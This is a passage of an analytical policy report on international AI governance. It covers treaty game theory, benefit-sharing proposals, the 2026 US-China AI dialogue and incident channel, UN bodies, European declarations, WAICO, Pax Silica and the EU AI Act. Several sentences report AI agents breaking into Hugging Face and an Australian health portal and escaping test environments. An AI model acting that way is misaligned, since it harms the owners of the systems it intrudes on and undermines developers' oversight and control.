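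Professional norms work well when everyone benefits from following the same standard. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, for example, biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that norms will be too weak if breaking them brings great wealth or military power. National standards have a similar problem, because a country that takes shortcuts may overtake one that doesn't. They think the four remaining arrangements could cover states' military AI.

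| Arrangement | Why states might accept it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few states hold the technology, follow rules on its use and compensate the rest | The leaders keep their position and need little intrusive inspection | The holders may go on racing each other |
| All states accept limits, with inspections | Each is safer from a rival's breakthrough | The leader gives up most, and a great power may refuse inspectors |
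| One international body has a monopoly | Inspectors need not judge what each state's own projects are for | A state could take control of the body, or the body could seize power |
| One state dominates | The others may have no choice | Everyone depends on that state's restraint |

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the first option the most feasible, and call it "NPT+" after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One advantage is that cheating matters less, since a tenth nuclear power changes the balance much less than the first did. They found no treaty since 1868 in which great powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. The major powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The ban had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it.

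NPT+ works best if the danger from AI levels off as it improves, as the danger from nuclear weapons did once extra warheads added little. If better AI always brings more power, the few who hold the most advanced AI will keep taking risks to get ahead of one another, and NPT+ would reduce proliferation but would not end the race or the concentration of power.

AI could also weaken the usual method of enforcing agreements, in which each state cooperates only if the other did so last time. In the first game above, a state that cheats for one year and then faces retaliation gets 4 + 1 = 5 over two years, while one that cooperates gets 3 + 3 = 6. But if a single breach gave the cheat permanent dominance, other states could not retaliate. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this as a real possibility with advanced AI.

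States are likely to accept more rules while they are unsure who will win the AI race. A state that might lose wants protection for losers, but its interest will fade as it becomes more confident of winning. A successful agreement can also weaken, because companies press for permission to sell the technology once the threat seems smaller. After the Cold War, for instance, Western governments replaced a strict system of export controls with a weaker one.

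### Chips for Peace

The best-known attempt to combine penalties and rewards in one AI agreement is the plan of O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to spread civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies start a group open to most states willing to make three commitments:

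- *Safety regulation.* Each member would hold its own frontier developers to common standards aimed at preventing catastrophes.
- *Benefit sharing.* The states that gained most from AI would help the others to benefit, especially poorer members.
- *Nonproliferation.* Members would stop outsiders from acquiring dangerous models, using better security, export controls and perhaps limits built into chips.

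Each commitment makes the others easier to accept. Shared benefits compensate members for the burden of following the rules, and nonproliferation prevents outsiders from undercutting them. A central organisation would write the standards, each state would apply them at home, and international experts and other members would check compliance. A state that persistently broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to the best chips and models. That threat would be credible because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain.

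O'Keefe suggests letting recipient countries choose from subsidised use of advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local experts, and cash. He wants these countries to help design the agreement from the beginning. Many of them think the International Atomic Energy Agency's aid programmes promised more than they delivered, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

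He acknowledges that governments might go easy on their own leading companies, and especially on their own military projects, and that the organisation would need a large and reliable budget. He also acknowledges that the plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and didn't join. In late 2026 Huawei was still making only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, so the threat to withhold chips remained strong. But the offer of models had lost some of its value, because anyone could download Chinese models that were only months behind the American ones.

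Later writers have mostly developed what recipient countries would be offered. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and profits. Belfield compares such offers to biodiversity agreements, which give poorer countries benefits in exchange for access to their genetic resources. Other proposals would use chips as leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended ranking countries in tiers for American exports and using chips in deals with states that might side with either superpower.

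The promises in draft treaties can be much vaguer. Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), commits its members only to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing AI's benefits worldwide. A state would struggle to show that anyone had broken that promise, so the promise is a poor reason to give up an AI programme.

### Sharing products or the means to make them

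The most useful benefits are often the hardest to take back. O'Keefe warns that a state might accept shared chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

| What a member could receive | How it could help a state that cheats | What the supplier could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Use of hosted models | Only through answers it has already received | All future use |
| Time on computers abroad | Little, if the host checks each job | All future use |
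| Chips in its own country | It could train its own models | New chips and repairs |
| Model weights | It could run and modify the model | Later versions only |
| Income | It could buy chips or hire staff | Future payments |
| Safety technology | Some methods also make models more capable | Later methods only |
| A vote | It could delay action against itself | The seat |

In the earlier inequality, suppose racing alone is worth 4 and shared benefits are worth 3. If a state that cheats loses all the benefits when caught, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it can keep them, the benefits do not deter cheating, and the required chance goes back up to 33%. If the shared chips also raise the value of racing alone from 4 to 5, the required chance becomes 50%. Sharing benefits that a state can keep after cheating and use to race can therefore make an agreement less stable than sharing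 none.

This is a strong argument for sharing products, but it leaves recipients dependent on a supplier that can cut them off. GovAI, which published Clare and colleagues' work, lists technological self-determination among the motives for benefit sharing, and hosted access alone does little to provide it. Some American advice even treats dependence as an advantage. CNAS (2025) recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that states develop and govern AI within existing inequalities of power.

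Dependence also weakens the offer. If a recipient thinks there is a 40% chance that the supplier will cut it off whether or not it complies, benefits it would otherwise value at 3 are worth only 1.8, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 17% to 21%. The American order of June 2026, which withdrew two models from all foreign users, gave sceptical governments good reason to calculate this way.

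A better arrangement would let suppliers withdraw benefits only when several members agreed that the recipient had broken the rules. O'Keefe hopes a formal system of export controls would restrain the stronger members in a similar way. A joint body could also hold the benefits itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool members' money, buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. A body that bought from several companies would be harder for any one government to cut off. The recipient would be further protected if it had chips in its own country that could run approved models but not train new ones, provided engineers could make those chips resistant to tampering.

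### What leaders would want

Leading states have the most to lose from an agreement and are the hardest to compensate. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any offer would persuade a state with a large lead to give it up. The best inducement may be that its rivals accept the same limits, since a state that already leads in wealth and AI would gain little from money or access to foreign models. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a suggestion that benefit sharing could appeal to leading states that want to sell more AI abroad.

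Penalties also work poorly against a leader that controls much of the chip supply itself. Its promises to share would matter most after it had built superintelligence, but that is also when it could most easily stop paying its partners. Partners would be safer if they received money or assets early, but transferring chips and weights early would spread dangerous capabilities. Paying cash into a fund outside the leader's control would avoid most of this problem.

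### What followers would want

A state that is behind in AI but has its own laboratories can try to catch up instead of joining, so membership must be worth more to it than that chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Stafford and Trager's finding that firm guarantees to share the benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race. Poorly designed restrictions can have the opposite effect. A state that is short of computing power and afraid of its neighbours may neglect safety to keep up, so it might want a promise of military protection as well as AI.

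China is the most important follower and the hardest to fit into a plan like O'Keefe's. The United States already denies it the best chips, so threatening to withhold them has little force. Restoring access could be a substantial reward, but it would also help China race if the agreement failed. Releasing chips in small batches after successful inspections would limit that risk. China would probably also want limits on American training and an equal say in the rules, and hosted access can't replace either.

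### States with no AI industry

Most countries can't build frontier AI, so they give up very little by promising not to. They can still help to enforce an agreement by refusing to host hidden data centres, stopping smugglers and adopting the common rules. Some can also bargain with their minerals, cheap electricity or large markets. They have the strongest interest in preventing both uncontrolled spread and monopoly control, because they would suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack that began elsewhere and could do little to resist a dominant AI power.

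Leading countries can easily offer a small country too little, because its refusal alone would hardly matter. Fifty countries that negotiated together could demand guaranteed access, a fixed share of income and votes on when suppliers may withdraw either. Leading countries may try to prevent this by making separate deals, which governments can join very quickly. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar signed up to the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. How long a member stays will depend on what it receives after signing and whether it could manage without those benefits.

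## What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two governments had announced no shared limits on chips, training runs or models.

### From Geneva to Washington

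After meeting in San Francisco in 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and how to govern it worldwide. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

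The commitment on nuclear weapons is still the most precise one on AI that the two governments have made together, because it specifies one decision and who must make it. They probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The agreement included no way to check that either side was keeping it.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two months later, the governments had announced few details, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

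On 20 September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent said the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the talks within the trade consultations gives them a regular venue, but a dispute over tariffs could also stall them.

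Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, both governments published lists of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both lists included a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Chinese list also included a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

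### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange may be the most useful item on the agenda, because a treaty that paused dangerous projects would need tests that both governments accepted.

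Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in several ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. These rules differ a great deal in practice. If a general ordered an attack and let AI choose every target, the attack would satisfy the last rule but break the first.

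The Chinese account is vaguer still. In a report for the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang (2026) quote Xi as calling for the two countries to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but do not mention military AI. Trump told NBC that the two leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

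| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session after September | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in decisions | Not mentioned |
| General rules, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | AI must stay under human control |

The names differ because Trump wants the US government to call all AI "super intelligence". The American term therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as systems far better than humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had adopted the term. But the Chinese list of results uses "AI" throughout, and the Chinese report on Shenzhen uses "superintelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump. The disagreement seems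 harmless for now, but a treaty would need a shared definition of what it limited.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. In October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman would not say when it would meet or whether senior officials would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the session was still due on 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his reported remarks afterwards nor the Chinese account describes a separate session there. Officials may have met privately or let the date pass without meeting. Neither government is known to have announced a result by early December.

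Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, which could later cover AI. They expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What a warning can do

An incident channel lets one government tell another quickly that something has gone wrong and that it did not intend harm. American commentators have compared the idea to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was an encrypted telegraph link. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963 because slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

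AI creates a similar problem because the victim of an attack may not know whether it was deliberate. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. If agents from an American laboratory did the same to a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether the United States had attacked them.

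A simple calculation shows how much a warning might help. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect the United States to send a warning after 80% of accidents, and to send a false one to disguise 20% of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 50% to 80%. If none arrives, it falls to 20%. (All these figures are invented.)

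The second result is a drawback of having a channel. An intrusion without a warning looks more deliberate, even though the government might be silent only because it doesn't know about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal. CCTV reports that OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If companies detected only half of such accidents in time, the United States could warn China about 40% of them. An intrusion with no warning would then have a 43% chance of being an accident, but officials who expected prompt warnings would still put the chance at 20%.

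The channel will therefore need rules that make companies report incidents to their own governments quickly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, questions whether the two governments will use the channel effectively. Lim and Kok also consider it a gap that the private sector is not involved.

The two governments have not said publicly what would trigger an alert. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. In November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The November description might exclude a terrorist's use of another country's model, and it is unclear whether it covers theft of model weights. Open-weight models are also difficult because their developers can't monitor users.

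The two countries have also not said who would answer an alert or what would happen next. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the channel would need named contacts, a scale of severity and emergency procedures. Staffing matters because earlier channels have failed. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An alert might oblige the sender to shut down the system responsible, share technical details or simply keep talking. Each would reveal a different amount about the sender's AI.

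The channel may not exist yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it had started operating by early October. But in his speech five weeks later, Bessent still described it as something the two countries expected to set up.

### What the agreements do about the two dangers

The two governments have announced nothing that limits either one's ability to seek dominance through AI. Each can build as many data centres as it likes, train models of any size and automate its AI research in secret. Neither has agreed to admit inspectors, so neither would have a formal way to discover that the other was close to superintelligence.

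The military understanding might prevent some accidents, but it offers little protection against a would-be dictator. A president who personally approved every action by an AI-run army would comply with it, and would not need soldiers who might refuse orders.

A human decision can also depend on what an AI system has told the person making it. CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the identification just in time. If the officer had trusted it, a human would still have made the decision to board, but on the basis of the chatbot's error.

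The agreements also do little about the spread of dangerous capabilities. They contain no rule on releasing open weights and no security standard for protecting closed ones. The closest thing to a commitment is Xi's remark to Trump in September, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Exchanging testing methods could help laboratories in both countries find dangerous capabilities before release, but each government would still decide for itself how to respond. The tighter chip controls that the United States announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting were a unilateral decision.

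The strongest argument for these modest steps is that they could prevent a war neither side wants. The Cold War hotline had the same limited purpose and did not stop the nuclear arms race.

### Both sides still want to win

The agreements are modest partly because neither government wants to slow down. Trump has said beating China is the main thing in AI, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Early in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to build an "AI-first" military that would dominate every kind of warfare.

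China's public language is more cooperative. On 28 September its Foreign Ministry said it was ready to keep talking to the United States and wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). But Lim and Kok note that China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. It also rejected an accusation by three American agencies on 8 September that six Chinese companies had run "malicious campaigns" to copy American models.

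Each side has treated calls for caution as a trick to help the other. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders called for stricter regulation in September, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China. Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both suspicions make some sense if only one country slows down. A binding limit on both countries that each could verify would partly address them, but the talks have not got that far.

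Dialogue can also serve competitive aims. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking to China helps the United States understand the country's progress and identify vulnerabilities it might otherwise miss the chance to exploit. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal very little.

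### Why start with two powers

An AI agreement without both the United States and China would leave out a leading developer. By Epoch AI's count, more than four fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in these two countries. If both kept to a limit on large training runs, few others could exceed it soon.

Small negotiations are also easier to finish. Suppose each government has an independent 80% chance of accepting a set of limits. The chance that two governments both accept is 64%, but the chance that ten all accept is 11%. In practice, governments influence one another, and many would probably find it easier to accept limits that the United States and China had already adopted. The two could also settle technical questions, such as how to inspect a data centre, before asking others to join.

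They also share an interest in preventing misuse. An engineered virus could spread to both countries wherever a terrorist released it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made a related point about loss of control when he told CCTV that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to avoid nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that no country today wants AI to take over.

Despite their shared interest, the two countries would still have to settle which of them gives up more. China would lose more from limits on open weights, because free models are one of its main ways of winning users abroad. The United States has far more compute, so it would lose more from limits on training. China could agree to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models in exchange for a US cap on training that Chinese inspectors could check. Nothing in the published accounts of the 2026 summits suggests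 that the two countries have discussed such a bargain.

### A duopoly over everyone else

The main objection is that an agreement between two powers could create a duopoly, in which they jointly control the most capable AI and everyone else has to accept their decisions. They might ban others from training large models while keeping their own. Each might also let the other use AI to dominate its neighbours or its own citizens, in return for being left alone.

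China has made a version of this objection itself. On 16 November a journalist asked its Foreign Ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Zeng (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that the spokeswoman replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles. A pact open only to China and the United States would have even fewer members than the American agreement.

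The objection applies more to a future treaty than to the 2026 agreements, which give the two governments no new powers over anyone. But the incident channel already shows how other countries could be left out. Australia was the victim of a real incident and did not hear about it for nearly three months, and it would have learned nothing through a channel between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could easily fix this by promising to pass each warning to any country at risk.

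A duopoly might not last, either. If one power pulled far ahead, the other could no longer restrain it, and countries that had given up their own AI programmes would face a single dominant state. If other countries refused to give up their programmes, the two powers would have to either tolerate the spread of dangerous models or use force to stop it.

An agreement that starts with the United States and China could later include other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of matching American and Soviet drafts in 1967. The superpowers needed other countries' signatures, so those countries were able to get the disarmament article and the 25-year term added. The United States and China would need other countries less in an agreement on AI training, since most could not build frontier models anyway. Other countries would therefore do better to press for votes, inspections of both powers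 and an expiry date before the two governments settle the terms.

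## What the United Nations, coalitions and middle powers are doing

Countries outside the talks between Washington and Beijing have tried to influence AI through the United Nations, joint declarations, new organisations and their own laws. Of the arrangements in place by early December 2026, only the European Union's law could force a foreign developer to change what it does. The others gather evidence, promise cooperation or coordinate trade.

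### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, where the governments of all UN members can discuss that summary and compare their rules. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or issue binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. The United States objected when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026.

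At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three threats that need international cooperation: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The declarations that governments signed that autumn mention misuse and human control but do not directly address concentration of power. Dario Amodei, who runs one of the few companies that might acquire such power, named only misuse and loss of control.

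Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids members from developing them by any method, so a new ban would add little unless it also regulated which models developers may release. The Security Council could impose such a rule on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

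Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious request on 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres can't make governments negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to pursue the idea. A year might be enough to agree on common tests, but it is probably too short for an inspection system, since the International Atomic Energy Agency opened four years after Eisenhower proposed it.

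### Two declarations led from Europe

On 21 September, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It was signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The signers want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day.

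*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that this coalition began informally, when Norway's prime minister texted Mark Carney, his Canadian counterpart, who agreed to join within ten minutes. Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. That board recommends rules for banks, but each country decides whether to make them law.

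France hosted the second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions.

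The signers promised a common framework for testing frontier models, a public collection of test results that are safe to publish, and quicker warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This is the most useful of the developers' promises, because many rules apply only after a model's release. However, the developer controls the shutdown, so the promise protects against accidents but not against a developer that wants to misuse its own AI.

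Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On open weights, they only acknowledge that people can remove a model's safeguards and that this matters. The Dutch copy lists "verification" among urgent needs, but the Canadian copy omits it, and neither specifies who would verify anything. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

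The Paris Call relies partly on an existing network of government AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were the United States, Britain, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Members develop testing methods and have tested models together, but the network cannot demand access to a model or block its release. Its work could still matter a lot, because governments won't agree to pause a project over a failed test unless they trust the test. China was not a founding member, which limits how far the network can build that trust.

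### China's organisation and a plan centred on the UN

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. Its 29 founding members include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the founding agreement as a treaty, which gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than the European declarations.

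Its stated purpose is much vaguer. The agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Published accounts mention no inspections, limits on training or rules about open weights. The clearest benefit for poorer countries was China's own promise of 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If only the other 28 founders shared them, each would get about 36 a year. WAICO is not known to have made any major decision by early December.

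Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and said AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO might help its members depend less on American companies, but if they used Chinese models on Chinese terms instead, they would depend on Chinese companies.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* makes a related proposal that would put the UN at the centre. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It is dated November 2025 but appeared on a research archive a year later. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The paper's contributors came from Chinese technology companies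 and from universities in several countries, but most of the writing group worked at Chinese institutions.

The paper lists monopoly of compute, data and chips among the risks that the world should govern. It also argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that use them. This criticism fits China's interests, but smuggling and cheaper training give it some support. The opposite case is also strong, because China's shortage of chips suggests that the controls have at least slowed China down.

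Zeng and colleagues draw on four international bodies for their design:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical help.
- The climate panel, the IPCC, gives governments a shared account of the science.
- The World Health Organization has binding rules on reporting outbreaks.
- The World Trade Organization settles disputes between its members.

The trade example is less encouraging than the paper suggests. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that lost a case could then leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges. An AI court would have the same weakness if a leading state could block its appointments.

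### Pax Silica

The United States has built its main coalition, Pax Silica, around the supply of chips, minerals, energy and data centres. Seven countries signed its non-binding founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). A separate statement about AI's opportunities has another 35 signatures. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that Pax Silica offers trusted partners American technology and had so far attached no licensing requirements.

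In November ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

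Funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the United States would finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Cargo checks could help find smuggled chips. If the working groups also produced shared lists of suspicious buyers, a smuggler refused by a dealer in Singapore could not simply try one in Dubai.

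Pax Silica could therefore reduce the spread of advanced hardware, but would also strengthen a supply chain led by the country that already has most of the world's compute. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, calls Pax Silica a small, exclusive circle that blockades the supply chain in the name of security. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a partner country, protested against a planned hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

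### How European law reaches American companies

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

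Losing access to the European market can cost a company much more than a fine. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, would face a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, but losing its European customers would cost it €10 billion in revenue every year. It has a strong reason to comply as long as compliance costs less than that.

European officials now have a case in which they could use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, starting as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. But the law exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the EU can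 regulate a model that a company sells in the EU but has little control over a stronger one that the company uses only in California.

The Act also limits some government uses of AI. It bans social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it, and tightly restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. But it excludes AI used solely for military or national security purposes, so it would do little to stop a government from using AI to dominate other countries. It also covers the most capable open-weight models, though it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

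Enforcement would also hurt Europeans. Hospitals and banks that used a model every day would need a replacement at once if the Commission removed it. The United States could retaliate with tariffs or tell the company to withdraw its other products. The Commission's threat to remove a model is most believable when the model is new and no one in Europe depends on it yet.

### Which danger each arrangement addresses

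| Arrangement | Members | Binding? | Against monopoly control | Against uncontrolled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | No | Gives smaller states a voice | Evidence about misuse |
| Call for Control | 21 countries and the European Commission | No | Outside evaluation of companies | Shared incident reports; a possible verification body |
| Paris Call | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list | No | Protection for whistleblowers | Common tests and quicker warnings |
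| Network of AI institutes | 10 founding members | No | Very little | Better tests for dangerous abilities |
| WAICO | 29 countries | A treaty, with no known limits on AI | Training and technology from outside America | Very little |
| Pax Silica | 25 countries | No | Works against it, by strengthening the leader's coalition | Protection of chips and technology |
| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Yes, with fines | Makes foreign companies answer to a second authority | Security and risk rules for the strongest models |

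Most of these arrangements do more to address misuse than domination. Where they address concentration, they focus on companies or unequal access. The EU's law restricts some domestic government uses of AI, but none of the arrangements is known to limit a government's military or intelligence AI, probably because governments wrote them.

### What middle powers could do

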